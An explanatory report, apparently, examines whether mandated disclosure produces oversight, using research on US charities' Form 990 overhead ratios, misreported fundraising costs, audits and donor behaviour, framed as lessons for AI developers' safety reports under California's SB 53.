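# Does mandated disclosure enable oversight? Evidence from charity reporting and its lessons for AI safety reports

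## What is a mandated report supposed to achieve, and by what steps?

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to publish information about oneself or file it with an authority. The United States has imposed such duties since at least 1906, when Congress required accurate labels on food ingredients. Companies that sell shares to the public have had to reveal their earnings and liabilities since the 1930s, and similar duties now cover nutrition, car safety, school results and toxic pollution. The federal government alone adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005, according to a count from the book *Full Disclosure* cited in The American Prospect.

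Legislators usually want disclosure laws to make careless or wasteful organisations change, as well as to inform the public. Oversight means that someone outside the organisation learns of a problem and can make the organisation correct it. Whether a duty to publish produces oversight has long been a question about charities. It now also applies to companies that build artificial intelligence, some of which have had to publish safety information since 1 January 2026 under California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

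US charities are a good test case because their returns have been public for decades and most people who use the returns look for one number. Researchers have had time to check that number against other records and to see who reacts when it changes.

### What charities file and what AI developers publish

Most tax-exempt organisations in the US must file an annual return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. The full version is Form 990, which anyone may read. According to the IRS, organisations must file it if they have gross receipts of at least $200,000 or total assets of at least $500,000. Smaller organisations may file a shorter return, and those that normally take in $50,000 or less may file only an electronic postcard. Private foundations file a separate form.

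The most relevant part of the IRS's *Form 990* (2022) is Part IX, the statement of functional expenses. There, a charity lists its costs by kind and divides each among program services (the mission itself), management and general (administration), and fundraising. These figures give the program ratio, which is program spending divided by total spending, and the overhead ratio, which is administrative and fundraising spending divided by total spending, or one minus the program ratio.

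Suppose a charity spends $1,000,000 in a year. Its fundraising column includes $50,000 for a mailing that explains the symptoms of diabetes and asks for money. The $50,000 is a joint cost, meaning that it pays for an activity that serves both fundraising and the mission, and an accountant has to divide it between the two. The table shows what happens if the accountant moves all $50,000 to the program column.

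| | Mailing counted as fundraising | Mailing counted as program |
|---|---|---|
| Program services | $800,000 | $850,000 |
| Administration | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Fundraising | $80,000 | $30,000 |
| Program ratio | 80% | 85% |
| Overhead ratio | 20% | 15% |

The charity did the same things in both columns. The IRS has long known that the line between program and fundraising spending is hard to draw. Its instructions (IRS, 1992) told charities to disclose the joint costs of a combined educational campaign and fundraising appeal if they counted any part as program spending.

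Nonprofit Quarterly, a magazine for the sector, says that the form's real readers are rating agencies, donors, institutional funders and journalists, and that they all turn to Part IX to find a charity's overhead.

AI developers' safety documents are newer than charity filings and have no column totals from which a reader could calculate a ratio. A model card is a short document describing a model's uses, test results and limits. A system card is longer, is published when a model is released, and covers safety tests and safeguards. A frontier safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a test finds one. Here, "AI safety report" means any system card, transparency report or risk report that tells outsiders about the dangers of a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models of its time.

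### Four links

Between a published report and a better-run organisation there are four steps, and every one of them has to hold.

1. The report is accurate.
2. Someone reads it and understands it.
3. That reader does something different as a result.
4. The organisation responds by improving, and not by managing the figure.

The chain draws most on the work of Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a Harvard research project on transparency policy. They call these laws "targeted transparency". *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung) describes it as a tool governments use when rules, taxes or subsidies are impractical. An earlier paper with Elena Fagotto, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), sets out a six-part "action cycle". It starts with the policy and the new information, moves to what users perceive and do, and ends with what disclosers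 perceive and do in response. The cycle assumes that the information is accurate. That assumption is unsafe for charity accounts, where misreported ratios are a known problem, so the chain needs a separate link for accuracy.

Restaurant grading in Los Angeles County shows the cycle working as intended. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. An inspector calculates the grade from a 100-point checklist, deducting points for problems such as rodent droppings or food served twice. Fung and colleagues cite early research in which revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. Customers see the grade while they are still choosing where to eat, and they need no training to understand it. It also helps that the county does the measuring, so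 customers don't have to rely on restaurants to report their own hygiene.

Disclosure of hospital errors went badly at almost every step. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that these errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and it recommended that hospitals disclose the serious ones. State disclosure schemes had achieved little by 2004. Telling an error from an unpreventable bad outcome takes expert judgment, and under-reporting is hard to catch because few people witness the error. Most patients ignored hospital report cards and asked their doctor or family instead. Many had no real choice of hospital anyway, because their stay was unplanned or their insurer had already narrowed the options.

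A mandated report can change what readers do without achieving its purpose. Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that have effects from policies that are effective. In their example, a nutrition label leads a shopper to choose cookies that are low in calories but high in saturated fat. The label has had an effect, but it has not reduced the risk of heart disease. The same can happen with the organisations that report. After factories had to report their toxic releases, they cut the total, but some may have switched to unlisted chemicals that could be more toxic, and others changed only their method of estimating.

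The same paper reports that organisations often change their behaviour before any reader responds, which makes the chain harder to test. Manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, and food companies launched healthier products well before the nutrition label appeared. A study that finds no response to a published number may therefore have missed an earlier improvement that organisations made because they feared its publication.

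In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and judged that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. They thought such policies could succeed where the information is accurate, the rules keep ahead of disclosers' efforts to find loopholes, and the design starts from what ordinary people need.

### The case that disclosure usually fails

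In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), law professors Omri Ben-Shahar (Chicago) and Carl Schneider (Michigan) found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of just three states and reviewed the research on whether such mandates work. For loans, medical consent, contract terms and much else, they concluded that people mostly do not read the disclosures, do not understand them, or do not make better decisions because of them. They think the failure is inherent, because success requires lawmakers, disclosers and readers all to get a long series of difficult things right. Their argument is plausible even if each step usually succeeds, because four independent steps that each succeed 70% of the time will all succeed only about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24).

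They attribute much of the problem to readers, many of whom would rather not make complicated decisions at all. In one study they cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 on wanting information and 33 on wanting to make their own medical decisions. The number of disclosures is also a problem. The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), a short essay by the same two professors, gives the example of a mortgage form that the US consumer finance regulator carefully redesigned. The form scored well in laboratory tests, but at an actual closing the borrower receives it in a stack of at least 50 forms. Lawmakers who require disclosures all draw on the same limited public attention, and none has to account for how much the others have already used.

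They also argue that useless disclosure can do harm. Mandatory text crowds out information that people might have used. The cost of compiling it is largely fixed, so it is a greater burden for small organisations than for large ones. And legislators who have passed a disclosure law may think they have dealt with the problem and drop the harder measure that would have worked.

Critics have mostly accepted the evidence but disputed how widely it applies. Bubb (2015), in *TMI?*, agrees that disclosures meant for slow, careful reading tend to fail, but rejects a general presumption against disclosure and wants each type tested. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the two professors ignore many situations where disclosure seems to work. The restaurant grades appear to be one of those situations.

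For charities, the dispute is mainly about intermediaries. Ben-Shahar and Schneider have in mind a standard document that a layperson receives at the moment of decision, but nobody gives donors a Form 990. Instead, private watchdogs such as Charity Navigator read the filings and turn them into ratings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that watchdogs need mandates, since these groups can get the information anyway and often rely on their own product trials and user feedback. That argument is reasonable for products such as toasters, which a consumer magazine can buy and test, but much weaker for a charity's ledger or an AI developer's test results on an unreleased model. As Fung and colleagues point out, private parties cannot compel disclosure, and only a government can require everyone to report in the same format.

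### Pressure from the public, enforcement by an authority

The four links can run through two kinds of reader. On the first route, the reader is the public, meaning donors, customers, and the journalists and watchdogs who inform them. *Charity Watchdogs and the Limits of Information-Based Regulation* (Prakash and Szper, 2011) sets out the theory for charities, in which watchdogs present the filings in a convenient form, donors reward charities that spend on services and punish those that spend heavily on overhead, and managers adjust in response.

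On the second route, an official who can fine, sue or close the organisation uses the report as evidence. This arrangement is older: government departments used to collect facts about risk and performance mainly for their own experts, and most of what they collected stayed in the files. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes how the intended audience then shifted from officials who might shut down a failing business to consumers whose purchases would determine whether it survived.

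Public pressure needs many readers who can give their money elsewhere. Enforcement can work with a single reader, provided that reader has legal powers and the staff and will to use them. A false program ratio misleads a donor, who has no means of checking it, but an investigator who can demand the diabetes mailing and the invoice may be able to start a case from the same ratio, if the law punishes false filings. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence about tired and reluctant lay readers weakens the case for relying on public pressure but has little bearing on enforcement. A report almost nobody reads could still be worth having, but only if some authority does read it.

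### Why a law should be necessary at all

Economic theory gives a reason to think that good organisations will disclose without any law, and that this will force the rest to follow. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently made this argument in 1981. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) presents it as a "persuasion game", in which a salesman knows several facts about a product and may report or conceal any of them, but cannot misreport them. If reporting costs nothing and the buyer can tell when a fact is missing, the buyer should assume the worst about it, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

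Suppose many sellers have qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100, each seller knows its own quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no seller discloses its quality, buyers expect the average and pay 50. Every seller above 50 can then get a higher price by proving its quality, so they all disclose. The sellers who stay silent now range from 0 to 50, so buyers pay them only 25, which gives every seller between 25 and 50 a reason to disclose. The price paid to silent sellers falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and after nine rounds it is below 0.1. Economists call this unravelling. Eventually only the very worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing, and buyers can infer its quality from its silence.

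Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, many of them strong. Small changes to the example show how much the result depends on a few of them.

- **Buyers can verify the claims.** Without that, every seller announces 100, the announcement carries no information, and the price goes back to 50 for everyone.
- **Disclosure is cheap.** If proof costs 10, a seller of quality *q* keeps *q* − 10 by disclosing. When *q* is the best quality among the silent, silence brings *q*/2. The two are equal at *q* = 20, so every seller below 20 stays quiet.
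- **Buyers distrust silence.** If they go on paying 50 for an unlabelled product, the whole lower half of the market can hide.
- **Sellers know their own quality, and buyers know that they know.** Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) include this among the assumptions. Let one seller in five be ignorant of its own quality, and informed sellers below about 31 can pass themselves off as ignorant.

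Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the third assumption in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* One player in each pair received a secret whole number from 1 to 5. That player could reveal the number or say nothing, but could not lie, and earned more the higher the other player guessed. The guesser earned more for being close. In theory, everyone with a 2 or above should reveal it. Among the 324 subjects, about 95 percent of those who drew a 4 or a 5 did so, but most of those who drew a 2 kept quiet and earned more by doing so, because guessers overestimated the hidden numbers. Playing 45 rounds was not enough to correct this. Behaviour matched the theoretical prediction only in the version where players switched roles at random and learned the true number after each round. Donors almost never get such feedback about a charity.

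A mandate protects readers who are too trusting when an organisation stays silent, because it requires the organisation to report. It does not make the organisation's claims verifiable, and someone still has to check them. It can also give organisations a reason to learn less about themselves. Dranove and Jin report theoretical work in which sellers who must disclose what they find respond by looking less. They suggest that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all of them.

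### What a rewarded number does to the rest of the work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a theory of the fourth link. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and clear speech.

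In the simplest form of the model, a teacher divides attention between two tasks, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and the burden of the work, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), depends only on the total. The employer pays a base wage plus a bonus rate for each task, α₁ and α₂. An extra hour is equally tiring on either task, so the teacher spends it on the one with the higher bonus. An employer who wants the teacher to attend to both must therefore set α₁ = α₂. But if nobody can measure the second task, α₂ has to be zero, and any positive α₁ draws attention away from the second task. The best contract may then be a flat wage, provided the teacher would still do some work willingly. More generally, the case for rewarding one activity is weaker when the activities that compete with it for time are harder to measure.

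The same model covers cheating, which is effort that moves the measure without doing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the manipulation of accounting figures and a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving students test answers to improve her performance rating. Published scores can have similar effects even when no employer ties a bonus to them. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that hospital report cards encouraged hospitals to avoid the sickest patients.

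Donors who reward low overhead put a charity's managers in the same position as the teacher. The program ratio is easy to see, while the good that the charity does is hard to measure, and the two compete for the same money and attention. If the managers of the charity that spent $1,000,000 halve its administration budget to $60,000, perhaps by letting the bookkeeper go, and leave the savings unspent, the ratio rises from 80 to 85 percent. Relabelling the diabetes mailing had the same result. A donor who sees 85 percent on a rating site cannot tell whether the charity cut its administration, relabelled a mailing, or moved $50,000 from overhead into its programs.

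## How accurate are the overhead figures that charities report?

Raising money nearly always costs something, if only postage and staff time, so researchers who doubted charities' overhead figures began with charities that reported large gifts and no fundraising costs. In returns for the 1996 tax year, The Chronicle of Philanthropy identified 4,889 groups that had received at least $500,000 in private gifts. More than a quarter of them reported spending nothing on fundraising.

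### Charities that report no fundraising cost

The best-known figures come from the Nonprofit Overhead Cost Project, a five-year study by the Urban Institute and Indiana University. Its researchers analysed more than 250,000 Forms 990, surveyed about 1,500 nonprofits and studied nine in depth. *Functional Expense Reporting for Nonprofits* (Wing, Pollak and colleagues, 2006) found that 37% of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in contributions reported no fundraising costs, a figure for the year 2000 according to The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising*. Larger organisations reported zero less often, but a quarter of those that raised $1 million to $5 million did so, as did nearly a fifth of those that raised more. About 13% of nonprofits reported no administrative costs. Another 7% charged all their accounting fees to programs, although the IRS instructions give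 accounting fees as an example of an administrative expense.

In 2012 the Scripps Howard News Service ran a similar count for larger groups. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that 15,389 of them, or 41%, listed no fundraising costs, while the other 22,598 spent an average of seven cents for each dollar they raised. Of Goodwill Industries' 127 affiliates, 48 said they had raised a combined $387 million at no cost. The leader of a Rhode Island nonprofit told a reporter that she kept certain costs out of the fundraising and administration columns because she worried about her overhead rate.

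The 41% and the older 37% that Nonprofit Quarterly compares it with cover different sets of groups, so the increase does not show that reporting got worse. The older figure covers groups with at least $50,000 in private contributions. The 41% comes from Scripps Howard's study of 37,987 groups that had "collected at least $1 million", according to the text California ReLeaf published. Nonprofit Quarterly takes this to mean their annual budgets. A college funded by tuition can collect that much with very little fundraising.

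Counting exact zeros also misses charities that report a token amount. The research review *Donors and Non-Profit Organisations' Accounting Manipulations* (Jegers, 2010) cites work by Daniel Tinkelman on two samples of more than 16,000 organisations each. About half of the organisations reported fundraising costs below 1% of contributions.

Some of the zeros are probably true. CFO (2007), a magazine for finance executives, points out that a charity may rely on volunteers or receive all its money from one foundation. Other zeros depend on what the charity chooses to count. RBC Ministries, a religious nonprofit in Michigan, raised more than $29 million from about 513,000 people in 2004 and reported no fundraising cost. Its website promised donors a compact disc, but its finance chief said it did no telemarketing or direct mail and did not regard opening half a million envelopes as fundraising.

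A charity can also be correct to report zero fundraising costs if another organisation paid them. Many hospitals raise money through a separate foundation, and the IRS usually requires a separate return from each legal entity. For the 2004 fiscal year, Children's Memorial Hospital in Chicago reported more than $37 million in direct public support and no fundraising costs. The foundation that raised money for it spent almost $10 million to bring in $17 million.

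*Financially supported nonprofits and IRS Form 990 expense reporting* (Allen, Corradino and McAllister, 2024) tested this explanation by comparing charities with and without support from related organisations. The supported charities were likely to report zero or understated fundraising costs and zero administrative costs, and the more support they received, the more likely this was. Some of the returns in the 37% and the 41% therefore follow the rules, but a donor looking at the hospital's return still sees no fundraising costs, and has to know that the foundation files separately to find them.

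### Checking returns against a second record

To tell false reports from odd but honest ones, researchers need a second record of the same spending. They had one for California's nonprofit hospitals, whose accounts should have been the same in two databases, only one of which was public. Jegers describes how Ranjani Krishnan, Michelle Yetman and Robert Yetman compared the two for 719 hospital-years between 1994 and 1998. Program spending was on average $13.9 million higher in the public database. Of the 95 hospitals that reported no fundraising cost, at least 19 were visibly raising money. In a later study, *Expense misreporting in nonprofit organizations* (2006), the same three researchers concluded that improper reporting explains at least some of the reports of zero fundraising cost.

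Telemarketing allows a more direct test. Several states make professional fundraisers report how much each campaign collected and how much of it reached the charity. The charity should report the same campaign on its Form 990, but no authority makes sure that the two agree. *Misreporting Fundraising* (Keating, Parsons and Roberts, 2006) compares them, using reports from eight states for 1995 to 2004 that covered 16,977 campaigns after duplicates were removed. In the median campaign, the charity received 29% of what donors gave. Matching names to tax filings produced 4,063 annual returns from 1,382 nonprofits, including police and firefighter groups that are not charities in the strict sense.

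They looked for two kinds of error. If a return showed no fundraising expense, or showed total contributions smaller than the telemarketers alone had collected, they concluded the organisation had recorded only what was left after the fundraiser took its fee. If contributions looked right but total fundraising expense was smaller than the telemarketers' fees, they concluded the organisation had put part of the fees in another column. By these tests, 27% of returns left out the fee and another 9% moved some of it. In total, 36% of returns had one of these errors, with 16% reporting no fundraising expense and 20% reporting too little.

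The tests miss many errors. A charity with $1 million in ordinary gifts and $100,000 in other fundraising costs would pass both, even if it left a $50,000 telephone campaign out of its accounts. The tests could also flag accurate returns, since a campaign may straddle two financial years. To allow for this, Keating and colleagues compared one year of campaigns with three years of contributions and fundraising expenses. At least 14% of returns still appeared to leave out the fee, and at least another 4% appeared to move part of it. Keating and colleagues also found 1,024 cases in which telemarketers had collected at least $25,000 in a year for an organisation with no Form 990 on record. The filing threshold at the time was $25,000 in revenue, so some groups may have avoided filing by recording only the net proceeds.

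The published version of the study, Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2008), found that 74% of returns failed to report telemarketing expenses properly, about twice the earlier figure of 36%. Jegers gives the same sample size for the published version, so a stricter definition of proper reporting probably explains the increase. According to the working paper, most of the organisations that seemed to underreport telemarketers' fees had entered them under "other" fundraising expenses instead of on the form's separate line for professional fundraisers. That mistake breaks the instructions but doesn't change the program ratio. If it accounts for most of the increase, 36% is the better estimate of how often the ratio itself was wrong.

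### One campaign, three program ratios

Keating and colleagues use an example to show how much the treatment of a telemarketer's fee matters. A nonprofit collects $100,000 in a year. It spends $60,000 on programs, $10,000 on administration and $20,000 on fundraising, and saves the remaining $10,000. It then hires a telemarketer, who collects $25,000, keeps $18,750 and hands over $6,250, all of which the nonprofit spends on programs.

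| | Only the $6,250 recorded | Whole fee recorded as fundraising | Half the fee recorded as program cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $106,250 | $125,000 | $125,000 |
| Programs | $66,250 | $66,250 | $75,625 |
| Administration | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Fundraising | $20,000 | $38,750 | $29,375 |
| Total spending | $96,250 | $115,000 | $115,000 |
| Program ratio | 69% | 58% | 66% |

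The rules require the accounting in the middle column. In every column the nonprofit saves $10,000 and does the same amount of work, so an error of 11 percentage points does not change its bank balance. The Better Business Bureau's Wise Giving Alliance, a charity watchdog, asks charities to spend at least 65% of their budgets on programs, and the nonprofit would miss that standard only if it kept its books correctly.

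CFO magazine found a real case involving much larger sums in New York's records for 2004. Telecomp raised $724,945 for New York and Presbyterian Hospital and passed on $222,595, but the hospital reported no fundraising costs that year. The hospital told the magazine that the $502,350 difference was immaterial. That may be true of a large hospital's program ratio, but it is hardly true of its fundraising costs.

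### Joint costs and donated goods

Leaving out a telemarketer's fee breaks the rules, but a charity can also change its ratio considerably within them, most obviously through joint costs. Accounting standards let a charity divide a cost like that of the diabetes mailing if the activity meets certain conditions. Charities mostly divide costs this way for direct mail.

The American Heart Association (AHA) shows why the results are hard to interpret. Its finance chief, Walter Bristol, led a task force that examined every activity with overlapping purposes and wrote guidelines for dividing the costs. The AHA also began adding more health advice to its fundraising events, such as leaflets on quitting smoking and learning CPR at a sponsored walk, which allowed it to charge part of the cost to programs. Its program ratio rose from 73.2% in 2002 to 78.1% in 2005, according to CFO magazine. That increase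 may reflect useful teaching, a new way of dividing old costs, or both.

In 1998, the accounting profession issued new rules for dividing joint costs. Krishnan and colleagues found that nonprofits became less likely to misreport fundraising expenses afterwards. Keating and colleagues found no change in how often nonprofits moved telemarketing fees out of the fundraising column. Both results could be right, because the rules might have led charities to stop reporting zero fundraising expenses without leading them to divide costs any better.

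Charities also have discretion over how they value donated goods. A food bank records donated food as a contribution when it arrives and as program spending when it goes out. Since nobody paid for the food, the food bank has to estimate its value. Hager, Pollak and colleagues (2004), in *The Quality of Financial Reporting by Nonprofits*, studied a food bank with cash expenses of around $500,000 a year and $2 million in donated food. If $150,000 of the cash went on overhead, overhead would be 30% of cash spending. It would be 10% of total spending if the food were valued at $1 million, and 6% at $2 million. Changing the estimate would affect the ratio more than most savings the managers could make in the office.

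Donated space and professional services distort the figures in the opposite direction, because Form 990 leaves their value out of total expenses. A funder told one of the nine organisations in the Overhead Cost Project that it would lose its grant because overhead exceeded 30% of spending. That figure was calculated correctly, but the funder drew the wrong conclusion from it. Under ordinary accounting rules, which include donated space and services, the organisation's overhead was 12%. For the ratio to fall that far, the donated help must have been worth about one and a half times the organisation's other spending.

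### Incentives or poor bookkeeping

In their case studies, Hager and colleagues found that virtually all the errors in functional expense reporting made overhead look too low. Random mistakes should sometimes make it look too high, so this is a good reason to suspect that pressure from funders affects the figures. It isn't conclusive, because an inexperienced bookkeeper who leaves the fundraising column blank also understates overhead, without any motive to do so.

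Krishnan and colleagues tested for motive more directly by measuring how closely donations and managers' pay followed the program ratio. Organisations were more likely to misreport where those links were stronger. Ling and Neely (2013), in *Charitable ratings and financial reporting quality*, found that highly rated human service charities were more likely than others to underreport fundraising costs and overstate their program ratios, as one would expect if some had earned their ratings by relabelling expenses.

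Keating and colleagues put more weight on lack of skill. The nonprofits that left out telemarketers' fees were small, with median assets of $255,000, compared with about $3.5 million for those that recorded the full proceeds. Among the charities in the sample, 52% of those that left out the fee used accrual accounting, which records income and costs when they arise instead of when cash moves, compared with 92% of the others. After controlling for size and other factors, the researchers also found that nonprofits with the most expensive campaigns were no more likely to leave out the fee than those with cheaper ones, even though a manager who wanted to hide a bad deal would have had the strongest reason to do so when the telemarketer kept nearly all the money raised.

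Small organisations also get less scrutiny, so their poor record could reflect opportunism as well as ignorance. Keating and colleagues did not measure how much donations or pay depended on the ratio, although the argument that incentives drove misreporting rests on that link. Their evidence shows that many organisations lacked accounting skill, but it does not rule out that some misreported deliberately.

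Accounts from inside nonprofits make incompetence a plausible explanation for inaccurate figures. Salaries are usually a nonprofit's largest cost, but barely a third of the organisations that Wing and colleagues surveyed tracked staff time by function in each pay period. At most of the nine case-study sites, one or two people decided at the end of the year how everyone had spent their time. Only 25% of nonprofits with foundation grants correctly treated the cost of writing the grant proposals as fundraising. One organisation's audited accounts showed more than $500,000 in fundraising expenses, but its Form 990, prepared by a tax specialist at the same audit firm, showed none. Nobody at the organisation had noticed when the researchers asked about it almost a year later. Christine Manor, an accountant who works with smaller nonprofits, told CFO magazine that she often trains the receptionist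 to keep the books.

In an experiment, researchers can rule out ignorance as a cause of misreporting by telling participants the true figure. Eric Chan of the University of Texas and Xinyu Zhang of Cornell did this with people on an online labour platform, according to UT Austin News' *Manager Pay Level Drives Misreporting of Nonprofit Financial Performance*. Participants chose between a job managing a nonprofit and another job, and the researchers randomly varied whether the nonprofit paid more or less. Each manager picked a real charity to benefit, privately received a program ratio, and could report it honestly or inflate it. Other participants acted as donors, who could trust the reported ratios or audit them.

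In Chan's online game, low pay attracted managers who cared about the mission, and they were much more likely to inflate the ratio than equally committed managers on higher pay. Chan attributes this to people feeling entitled to bend the rules for a cause they have given up income for. Higher pay attracted more people who mainly wanted money, and they cheated for their own benefit. Fining the manager worked better in the high-paying nonprofits, while fining the organisation worked better in the low-paying ones. Players face none of the professional or legal risks of signing a tax return, so the experiment cannot show how often real managers cheat. But it undermines the assumption that a manager's devotion to a cause makes their figures more trustworthy.

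A search for charities that just clear a watchdog's threshold found less evidence of manipulation. If managers adjusted their books to reach a standard, the reported ratios should bunch just above it. Jegers describes a study by Bhattacharya and Tinkelman that looked for this bunching among 111,894 organisations in 2001 and did not find it. The study included only organisations that reported both administrative and fundraising costs, which were 24% of the total, so it excluded any charity that had entered zero for either.

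### What audits change

Outside audits help somewhat, as we would expect if poor bookkeeping were the main problem. In Keating and colleagues' study, nonprofits required to have an audit were about 34 percentage points more likely to record telemarketing proceeds properly than similar nonprofits that were not. Among charities alone, the difference was 28 points. Audits had no measurable effect on whether an organisation moved part of the fee out of the fundraising column, but nearly every organisation in that comparison was required to have an audit, so there were few exempt organisations to compare them with.

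Wing and colleagues offer a reason why audits might catch a fee that was left out more easily than one recorded in the wrong category. Auditors had not seen the division of costs among programs, administration and fundraising as important. They also thought of the audited financial statements as the public document and held Form 990 to a lower standard, although it was the one donors mostly saw. Wing and colleagues propose that auditors press clients in stages, with a private letter in the first year, a note in the accounts in the second, and a qualified opinion in the third if nothing has changed.

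Accounting standards now require nonprofits to include a table of expenses by type and function, like the one on Form 990, in their financial statements, and auditors have to check it. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2017, so the older studies may understate what an audit achieves today.

Accuracy also depends on who prepares the return. *The role of the paid preparer in nonprofit reporting quality* (Gross and Neely, 2014) found that organisations that hired an outside accounting firm filed more accurate Forms 990 than those that prepared their own. Large firms did no better than small ones, though sole proprietors did worse. Preparers who filed many of these returns made fewer errors, so experience with the form seems to matter more than the size of the firm.

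Lenders may be stricter than either regulators or auditors. *The Effects of Governance on the Financial Reporting Quality of Nonprofit Organizations* (Yetman and Yetman, 2004) found that monitoring by lenders and donors had a more consistent effect on accuracy than regulation did. Nonprofits that borrow through municipal bonds often have to satisfy an insurer that guarantees the payments. The insurer investigates the nonprofit's finances before it agrees and continues until the debt is repaid. It can demand to see any of the books at short notice, and a refusal voids the policy. *The Effects of Governance on the Accuracy of Charitable Expenses* (Yetman and Yetman, 2012) found that reported program spending was also more accurate where boards monitored managers more closely, audits were better and regulators exercised more oversight.

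None of these researchers could assign audits or lenders to charities at random. A well-run charity finds it easier to borrow and can better afford a good accountant, so some of the apparent benefit of scrutiny may come from differences between the charities themselves. Audits can also miss deception. Yetman and Yetman (2004) describe a charity that collected more than $100 million a year to pass on to other charities and received a clean audit opinion every year. Its staff wrote cheques to the recipients, recorded them in the books and then voided them. The charity spent millions of dollars of what it collected on salaries and other operating costs. The authorities learned of this from two former employees who had been fired for questioning the accounts.

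### Ratios that never change

Zeros are easy to spot, so a careful manager would avoid them. In *Identical ratios*, Ling and Roberts (2024) looked for program ratios that stayed the same while a charity's spending changed, a less obvious sign. They studied 17,451 annual returns from 4,063 mostly large nonprofits between 2003 and 2015, and included only years in which total spending had changed by at least 5%. In 23% of those cases, the program ratio moved by less than half a percentage point.

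The charity from the diabetes example shows why a constant ratio is suspicious. It spends $1,000,000 and has a program ratio of 80%. Suppose it spends $100,000 more the next year, all of it on programs. The true ratio rises to about 82% ($900,000 out of $1,100,000). To report 80% again, the managers would have to move $20,000 of program costs into overhead. They might do so because donors who see 82% could expect at least that much the following year. An earlier study by Jones and Roberts, which Jegers summarises, found signs that nonprofits manage their accounts to keep the ratio steady.

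The 23% figure proves little on its own. If a charity's ratio changed at random each year, with a standard deviation of two percentage points, it would land within half a point of the previous year's figure about 20% of the time. As Ling and Roberts acknowledge, a charity that allocates its expenses by the same percentages every year could also report a steady ratio without intending to mislead anyone.

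The stronger evidence concerns which charities report identical ratios, and when. Identical ratios were more common among charities whose donations or executive pay had closely followed the ratio in the past, and among those that received government grants. They became less common during the 2007–2009 recession, when managers had a ready excuse for a change. The link with incentives held for nonprofits that reported an identical ratio several times but not for those that did so only once, as one would expect if many of the single cases were coincidences. Of the 2,180 nonprofits with at least one identical ratio, 454 had three or more. The statistical model explained only a small part of the variation between charities (a pseudo R-squared of 6.9%), so an identical ratio is a reason to ask questions but is far from proof.

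To see how charities kept the ratio steady, Ling and Roberts compared how each nonprofit divided its expenses in years when its ratio stayed the same and in other years. Most had adjusted several lines at once, especially employee benefits, payroll taxes, office expenses and travel, where an outsider has little basis for objecting to the division. They rarely changed the division of accounting and legal fees, which the IRS instructions largely assign to administration. Earlier research had linked size and sophistication to better reporting, but here the larger and older nonprofits were more likely to report identical ratios, possibly because their accountants know the rules well enough to reach a chosen number.

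Identical ratios from year to year were also more common in states with stricter charity laws, even though other research associates regulation with fewer reports of zero fundraising costs. Ling and Roberts suggest that regulators know to look for missing fundraising costs but may not yet know to look for unchanging ratios. *Misleading financial reporting in nonprofit organizations* (Ling and Roberts, 2023), a review of the field, concludes that no single remedy prevents every kind of misreporting.

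## Do donors use the figures?

A false program ratio misleads only people who rely on it. For public pressure to discipline charities, donors have to look at the figures and be willing to change their giving in response.

### How many donors look

Hope Consulting's *Money for Good* (2010) reports an online survey of 4,000 Americans with household incomes above $80,000, a group that made about three-quarters of all individual donations. Although 85% said they paid close attention to a charity's performance, only 35% had researched any gift in 2009, 21% had looked into performance, and 3% had given based on charities' relative performance. The 35% includes people who spent ten minutes on a single gift. Researchers sometimes mistakenly cite the 3% as the share of donors who do any research.

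About three-quarters of donors who did research spent less than two hours on it. Most (63%) wanted to decide whether to give to a charity they already had in mind, and only 13% were choosing between charities. When asked for the most important fact they had looked for, 25% named the share of money going to overhead and 24% named the amount of good the charity was doing. One focus-group member wanted administrative costs to be 25% or less. Another said, "I'm not a mini-foundation; don't treat me like one." Donors who check only whether overhead is below a limit will ignore most differences between charities, but they still give managers a reason to stay below that limit.

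Habit also limits how much donors can discipline charities. Hope Consulting estimated that only 14% of the money these households gave might move to a different charity. The rest went to the same organisations year after year.

Donors may search so little because they never find out whether they chose badly. An experiment at Ohio State University tested this with 484 undergraduates, who decided how to split $80 between themselves and one of four charities working in Africa, shown under false names. One student in forty, chosen by lottery, had their decision carried out. Before choosing, the students could read about each charity's finances and reviews at no cost. Half knew that if they donated, they would then see the charities' real names and a ranking based on outside evaluations, overhead and other evidence.

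In the first round, 16% of the students who expected a ranking read about all four charities, compared with 9% of those who did not. In a second round with new charities, 43% and about 10% did so. The students who expected a ranking also gave more often to the top charity in the second round, though the average gift stayed about the same. Students who expected no ranking looked up fewer than one charity on average, so free information was not enough on its own. Real donors are like these students, because nobody sends them a ranking after they give.

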